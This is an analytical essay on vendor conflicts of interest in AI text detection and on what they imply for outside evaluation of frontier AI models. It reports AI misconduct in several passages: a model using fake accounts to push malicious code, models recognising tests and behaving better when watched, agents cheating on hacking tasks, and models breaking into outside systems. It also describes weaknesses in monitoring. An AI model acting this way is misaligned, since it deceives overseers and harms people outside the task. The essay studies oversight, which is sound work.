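GPTZero's scans for fabricated references drew attention to a real problem and to its own product. *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (Nichols, 2026) mentions the scans when describing what the company does. GPTZero cites them in the announcement of its latest detector, GPTZero 5.0, along with investigations of the accounting firms EY and KPMG that the *Financial Times* covered. ICLR, whose submissions GPTZero scanned, has also hired the company, according to its founder. It isn't known whether the scan helped GPTZero win the contract.

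Despite this conflict of interest, anyone can check GPTZero's findings by looking up the references on its lists. Selection is a bigger concern, because the company chooses which conferences to scan and gains nothing from announcing that one of them was clean. The lists are therefore good evidence that particular papers contain fabricated references, but poor evidence of how common such papers are elsewhere.

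A vendor's estimate of the total amount of AI text is harder to check. GPTZero runs a website that put the share of AI content on the internet at 16% in June 2026. Pew Research Center, which sells no detector, used an open version of Pangram's detector and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the web, according to Stanciuc. The two may have counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that GPTZero exaggerates.

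Pangram has benefited from journalists' enthusiasm. CJR reports that Spero met Substack's cofounder through Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for *The Atlantic* and once worked at Substack. Sun had repeatedly urged Substack's staff to work with Pangram. She also attended a dinner hosted by Pangram the night before she recommended the company to the cofounder at an event. CJR doesn't report that Pangram paid her, and she may simply think the tool is good.

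### Selling detection and disguise together

Some vendors that sell detectors also offer tools that can defeat them. Workado did, and Originality.ai still does. Originality.ai promises that its *Free AI Humanizer* produces "undetectable AI text" that gets past many other detectors but not its own. This is a documented conflict of interest, because the company helps writers deceive its rivals' customers and then presents its detector as the remedy.

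Grammarly is more careful. In *Humanize AI*, it denies that the tool aims to bypass detection but acknowledges that it may remove features that detectors commonly flag. The company recommends being open about AI use and offers Authorship, which records whether a passage was typed, pasted or generated. This record can be better evidence than a detector score. But in a demonstration described in the University at Buffalo's *Grammarly's new AI tools*, a student could accept revisions meant to sound more human without reading them. QuillBot, a writing assistant, also offers a detector and a humanizer, according to a user guide from the University of Hyderabad library.

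Grammarly was still offering its humanizer in September 2026, three months after its parent company, Superhuman, agreed to buy GPTZero. Superhuman can therefore earn money both from a student who disguises AI text and from the university that tries to detect it. Detectors can also flag students who use a writing tool without meaning to cheat. Jasmine Ruys, who handles student conduct cases at College of the Canyons, told CalMatters that some students also attend another college that installs the paid version of Grammarly for them. The AI detector at College of the Canyons then flags their work.

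There is no evidence that GPTZero treats text from Grammarly's humanizer leniently, or that the humanizer's developers use GPTZero to evade detection. A buyer could check for leniency by having Grammarly and a rival rewrite the same AI-generated essays, then comparing how many of each tool's rewrites GPTZero catches. Repeating this after each update would show whether the new owner had changed anything.

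A vendor that sells a humanizer could also profit from false flags, because a wrongly flagged writer might buy it. Originality.ai had more false positives than Pangram or GPTZero in Epoch AI's test, but that could reflect a weaker model. Grammarly also sells a humanizer, and its detector gave low AI scores to all ten human-written articles in the Authors Guild's test.

### Investors, free access and rankings

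Pangram's investors also back the companies whose output it detects. Heer (2026), in *Pangram Announces a Round of Fundraising Led by Andreessen Horowitz*, objects that the same firms profit from funding both AI and the solution to the problems it causes. Pangram has a closer link to Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *Pangram Raises $50 Million From Andreessen Horowitz*, writes that the July round was led by the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic launched with the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures to support startups that use Anthropic's technology. Pangram's press release names only Menlo.

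Even if Faisal is right, it doesn't follow that Pangram is lenient with text from Anthropic's Claude models. In the Chicago and Epoch AI tests, Pangram missed Gemini text more often than Claude text, but both tests came before the July investment. A buyer can compare miss rates across language models in any newer test.

Researchers need many scans, so free access matters to them. GPTZero provided it for the admissions study, and with version 5.0 it began offering other researchers free credits, plus $1,000 each month for the best published finding made with its tools. Its suggested topics include benchmarking GPTZero against other detectors. The rules don't bar an unfavourable study from winning, but GPTZero will promote the winners on its social media channels, and researchers who hope to win can easily guess that it would prefer to promote a favourable result.

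GPTZero also advertises that 255 published papers have used its detector, but a paper can use a detector without testing it. By GPTZero's account, one group of ophthalmology researchers compared four commercial detectors on control articles before choosing GPTZero for their main study. A buyer reading any study that relies on a detector should look for a similar test done first.

Rankings deserve more suspicion. GPTZero's *Product Reviews* finds QuillBot's detector less effective than "dedicated tools such as GPTZero", and the company has also reviewed Copyleaks, Winston AI and Scribbr. GPTZero calls version 5.0 the most accurate detector on nine outside benchmarks, but later in the same announcement says it tested eleven. Superhuman, which owns GPTZero, says its own detector ranks first on the RAID benchmark. Originality.ai also calls its own detector the best. In Pangram's press release,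 a partner at Menlo, which had just invested in the company, calls Pangram "a clear #1 in quality".

GPTZero's website also invites people to join an affiliate programme. Such programmes normally pay members a commission for each customer they refer, so a member's favourable review may be an advertisement. It isn't known how many reviewers have joined or whether these commissions have changed any ranking. Buyers should check reviews for disclosures and referral links.

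Critics can have interests too. Goldbach used to build plagiarism-detection tools, and Do runs an education technology company. Both cite the 61% false-positive rate from 2023 as if it described current products.

### Has competition lowered error rates?

The error rates of leading detectors have fallen a lot since 2023. The false-positive rates in the admissions study were far below those that Liang and colleagues found that year. The two studies tested different essays, but the gap is much too large for that to explain all of it.

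Competition probably helped detectors improve. Pangram built its reputation on a low false-positive rate and designed its training method to reduce false flags. Spero told CJR that people ask why they should believe in his detector after a dozen bad ones. Vendors also lose customers when universities give up on detection altogether, as Yale's teaching centre has, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). But detectors might have improved without competition, because trained classifiers work better than perplexity scores.

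Weak products still stay on the market, as the Authors Guild's test showed. Greater accuracy doesn't bring vendors much higher prices either, since the most accurate tool in the Chicago study was also the cheapest.

Vendors have lowered their advertised false-positive rates faster than outsiders can verify them. GPTZero once promised a rate of at most 1%. It now claims less than 1 in 50,000 on essay-length texts, a rate 500 times lower. Confirming that would take a test on about 150,000 human-written texts with no false positives. Pangram's claims also rest mainly on internal benchmarks, a technical paper and a few favourable outside studies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection* (2026).

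To back its claim, GPTZero offers $1,000 to the first person who finds a human text of at least 750 words, written in 2020 or earlier, that version 5.0 scores as at least 75% AI. It also pays $100 for each shorter published example it accepts. This is better than asking customers to trust a number, and it may reveal real errors.

The rules exclude the most common kind of error, though: "Mixed results do not count." In the admissions study, most applicants whom GPTZero wrongly flagged under its loosest rule had only "mixed" verdicts. The $100 reward is also small compared with the cost of searching. If the claimed error rate is right, someone scanning 300-word texts at random would spend about $2,000 at GPTZero's 2025 prices to find one error, unless free credits covered the scans.

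Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 lowers an honest student's chance of being falsely flagged across 40 essays from about 0.4% to 0.08%. This gain is small compared with the uncertainty about edited text. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a Berkeley professor's op-ed as partly AI-written, and she said she had used AI only for editing. Pangram and the professor may both be right, and a lower false-positive rate on purely human text wouldn't have prevented the dispute.

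### Contract terms that shift the cost of errors

Cal State's discount shows that terms are negotiable. A university could ask for some of the protections below instead of a few cents off per student. These protections are proposals, not standard practice, and a small college may have to negotiate with others to get them. But buying jointly doesn't guarantee a good deal. California's community colleges buy through a league with more than four times as many members as Cal State, yet they pay more per student.

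The vendor should announce each update at least a month ahead, give error rates for the old and new models on the same texts, and keep the old model available until the end of term. Pangram offered versions 3 and 4 side by side for two months, which shows that keeping an old version available is feasible. The vendor should also label every report with the version that produced it.

The contract can set a maximum false-positive rate and require a test of it on the buyer's own texts. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and a university runs 3,000 of its essays from before ChatGPT through the detector. A detector within the limit would flag 15 or fewer on average. If 23 or more flags count as a failure, a detector with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would fail about 3% of the time by chance, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about 90% of the time. The contract also needs to specify whether "mixed" verdicts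 count as flags.

A failed test should cost the vendor money. The university could suspend payment until the tool passes, or receive a credit of $100 (the cost of two hours of staff time) for each wrong flag above the limit during normal use. A vendor will probably insist on capping these credits at the annual fee. Even with a cap, it would bear some of the cost of wrong flags, which now falls entirely on others.

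The contract should let the university's researchers test the tool in bulk and publish the results, including unfavourable ones, without the vendor's approval. If the vendor worries about evasion, the contract can let it withhold the names of humanizers from publication, but not the error rates.

Accused students should get the same report as the instructor, including the highlighted passages, the tool's version and the threshold. If a case goes to a hearing, the vendor should supply the tool's error rates for that kind of text in writing within a fixed time. This lets the student see what the accusation is based on, but the university still has to find other evidence.

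**Exit terms.** A ten-year contract like UC Berkeley's, worth nearly $1.2 million, is risky when a vendor may replace its model several times a year. The university should be able to drop the AI detector without losing the plagiarism checker, leave without penalty if the tool fails its test, and leave if the vendor is sold or changes its terms. In 2016, California's community colleges signed an agreement with VeriCite, a plagiarism-detection company that claimed no rights over student work. Turnitin bought VeriCite in 2018, and Turnitin's terms give it a perpetual licence to the papers. The contract should require the vendor to delete student work when the university leaves and forbid it to train new products on that work without permission.

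## Applying the record to outsourced AI oversight

Outsourced AI oversight means paying an outside firm to test, monitor or certify AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that such firms can confirm a developer's safety claims, contribute an independent method and provide expertise the developer lacks.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Critics of these arrangements could cite AI detectors as a warning.

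### The argument from detectors

The argument has four premises:

1. Errors are hard to see. Wrongly flagged students can seldom prove their innocence, and often nobody notices a missed AI essay.
2. The buyer doesn't bear the cost of most errors.
3. Methods are closed, so outsiders can't tell why a tool reached its verdict.
4. Scores replace judgement. Staff at several universities acted on a percentage even though their own rules told them not to.

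If all four conditions hold, a vendor can sell a poor product for years while its customers believe they have the problem under control. The argument is that if AI evaluators work under the same conditions, hiring them will reassure people without making AI much safer.

The detector market did better than this predicts, since the leading tools' error rates fell a lot. But outsiders could measure those rates, and AI evaluators' error rates are much harder for outsiders to measure.

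### Finding an evaluator's mistakes

Anyone testing a detector can use essays that predate ChatGPT, because people almost certainly wrote them. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable archive of models known to be safe. They have to judge how a model would behave in situations that may never have come up. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives personal views.

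Unlike an essay, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. While the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to get harmful code past a real software developer by applying pressure through fake accounts. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models noticing the evaluation.

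Test results alone can't settle that. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in a share $q$ of the rest. The evaluator then sees

$$\text{observed rate of misbehaviour} = (1-a)\,q$$

If the observed rate falls from 10% to 2%, training may have cut $q$ by four-fifths, or $q$ may have stayed at 10% while the model learned to recognise 80% of the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

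Some errors come to light when people read the records closely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 hacking tasks and audited each run. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Counting only honest solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of its logs. That figure is a share of all runs, and the matching figure for Kouremetis is about 15%, so the different denominators explain only part of the gap. The two audits may also have covered different models. Kouremetis published the study through Dreadnode, a security vendor with an interest in alarming results.

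Anthropic's own search for incidents also missed one. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch containing a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission while assembling records for METR, so the prospect of outside scrutiny helped. But outsourcing was also part of the problem, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in an environment that should have had no internet access.

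Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or about one for every 2.3 million flags. At ICLR, people could review each flagged reference, but nobody can read nine million transcripts, so the second check also depended on a model. Outsiders can't easily tell what it missed.

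### Who pays, and which error hurts them

A university buys a detector to check its students' work, but an AI developer that hires an evaluator is paying to have its own work checked. A false alarm hurts the client, which may have to delay a product, while a missed danger may mostly hurt people outside the contract. A developer that considered only its own interests would therefore prefer an evaluator that rarely raised an alarm.

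Under the rule given earlier for weighing detector errors, this preference could be far from the public's. If letting a dangerous model through is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, an evaluator should flag a model as soon as the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. But if the delay costs the developer ten times as much as its own share of the harm would, the developer's preferred cut-off is 91%, the same as the cut-off implied by Pangram's weighting of false accusations.

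The second premise is therefore only partly true here. Developers face lawsuits and lose customers when their models cause harm, but a large enough disaster would cost far more than any company could pay.

METR is not a typical paid auditor. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR also says that AI companies have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models). Even a developer that doesn't pay such an evaluator can put pressure on it by refusing access next time.

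Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a less direct connection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

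The evaluators' own independence standard misses some of these ties. The standard, from a group of twelve organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover recent jobs or pending offers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the form was still marked "No". METR disclosed the talks separately.

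These ties are a reason for concern, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding. METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. It found the company's evidence inadequate, and noticed that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion on the basis of other evidence.

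### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many plants had to have private firms audit their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the old system, and the other got a new one with four changes:

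- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random selection of the measurements, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but according to the back-checks, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

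The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. It also relied on a second engineer being able to measure the same chimney and get close to the true answer. AI evaluators lack an equivalent check, because a second evaluator who agrees that a model is safe may have been fooled in the same way as the first.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, since issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). The agencies also made bad forecasts of house prices, so payment is only part of the explanation.

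### What METR could see at Anthropic

Detector vendors usually keep their own methods secret. In METR's reviews of Anthropic, the developer decided how much of the evidence readers could see.

| METR's publication (2026) | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | No redactions, minor wording changes |
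| Automated-research review, November 5 | Private version of the risk report and other non-public data | Could redact non-public information | METR described any redactions that mattered |
| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

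The October review concerns misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

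The November publications concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote in its public report that the work was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called a speed-up of more than two plausible in the private version. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. People who read only the public report would have had little idea how close the company was to that threshold.

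For its own assessment, METR had access from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The team therefore had to rely on judgement, based partly on evidence that readers can't examine.

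According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Turnitin tells accused students less than this. But METR acknowledges, as Brinsa reports, that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

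AI companies can agree to outside evaluation without a right to approve the report, as the participants did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says, however, that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

### Gray Swan's public scores

METR explains its reasoning at length in its reviews, so nobody needs to reduce them to a score. The fourth premise applies better to public rankings. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

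A company choosing a model could reasonably treat the gap between 0.8% and 8.0% as important. But both numbers are averages over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so neither is the probability that an agent will cheat in the company's own work. A detector's false-positive rate similarly depends on the texts used to test it.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from judging whether the items are fair. An independent reviewer could inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. Gray Swan publishes its methodology, an independence policy, a change log and a way to report errors. It also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. The November contest drew 4,508 participants, who succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts.

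Gray Swan has a commercial interest similar to GPTZero's in scanning conference papers, because alarming results draw attention to a company that works on AI security. The results may still be correct. The tracker also includes prompt-injection results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The company therefore appears to be scoring something of its own alongside other developers' models, and another laboratory should run that test.

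### Licensing private verifiers

Under some proposals, the state would license private verifiers instead of letting developers pick their own evaluators. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits.

That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also make a wrong certificate worse for anyone the model injured. If developers could choose among licensed verifiers and pay the one they chose, the verifiers would have the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. Cotra also doubts that most of developers' safety claims are specific enough to verify, so she wants outside investigators to produce more evidence about the risks first. A state can license people to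 certify the strength of a bridge because engineers know how to measure it, but there is not yet a method for measuring a model's dispositions.

American developers' recent agreements with evaluators are voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the chosen assessors credible but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

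The European Union is considering firmer powers, under which access wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk and supports the change, reports that under draft rules from 2026, official evaluations could require access to a model's weights, the computers that run it, and whatever the developer's employees can use.

A public evaluator can also face pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. Replacing a private evaluator with a government one changes who can apply pressure, but the terms of the evaluator's work still need to protect it from that pressure.

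### What a sound arrangement needs

The records of detectors and pollution auditors suggest five requirements. They are proposals, and nobody has tested the whole set on AI evaluators.

An evaluator should publish its miss rate and its false alarm rate for each kind of dangerous behaviour. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the two rates, as it does for detectors.

No archive of known cases exists, so somebody has to create the cases for a seeded blind test. A third party can train some models to have a hidden flaw, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask the evaluator to find the flawed ones. Marks and colleagues tried a small version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model from outside, did not.

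The number of seeded models limits what such a test can prove. If an evaluator finds every flaw, the upper bound on its miss rate, with 95% confidence, is:

| Flawed models, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

Even 60 successes cover only the kinds of flaw the testers thought to plant. Dangerous behaviour that arises naturally might be better hidden, so the real miss rate could be higher.

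**Independent payment.** Developers should pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators and sets their fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start it. Starting it there would secure money quickly, but the Forum is an industry body, so someone else should choose the evaluators. The fund's evaluators also need guaranteed access to the models. Otherwise a developer could still punish a critical evaluator by shutting it out.

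Each finding should name the exact model, its safeguards and the date, and should lapse when any of these changes substantially. METR's October review covered Anthropic's risk as of July. The developer should keep the tested version available so that another evaluator can repeat the work.

**Appeal.** A developer should be able to contest errors in writing before publication, while the evaluator keeps the final say. Evaluators should also be able to appeal a developer's redactions to a reviewer paid by neither side, who can read the redacted evidence and decide whether the redaction is justified. In AI oversight, the public needs protection from findings that are too favourable to the client, whereas an accused student mainly needs protection from the detector's buyer.

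### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Building flawed models and repeating evaluations takes skilled people and a lot of computing, but back-checks don't have to cover every report. If a fund rechecks a random one in five of an evaluator's reports, it has a 67% chance of picking at least one bad report if there are five, and an 89% chance if there are ten, by the same formula as for false flags across a student's essays. These are upper limits on the chance of catching an error, because the second evaluator must also recognise it. Small checks can also be useful. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring within three weeks.

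The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic says some safety evidence could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details about training. Sharing it with outsiders also creates a security risk. Attackers stole an API key from METR earlier in 2026, though METR believes they did not access sensitive information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that November's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting details that could show rivals how to go faster.

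That argument can justify withholding a training method, but not an evaluator's miss rate on seeded tests, which would reveal nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude. Cotra also argues that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Where publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a second evaluator could examine it in private and publish only whether it agrees with the first.

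The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. Many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and barring all of them from oversight work would leave few evaluators. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for auditing them.

Medicine has a similar shortage of experts and uses partial exclusions. Bak-Coleman describes a rule of two American heart associations under which experts with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work while others write the conclusions. People negotiating a job with the developer should leave the evaluation altogether. Seeded tests also reduce the need for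 experts, because the organiser knows which models have a planted flaw and can score the results without being better than the evaluator at finding flaws.
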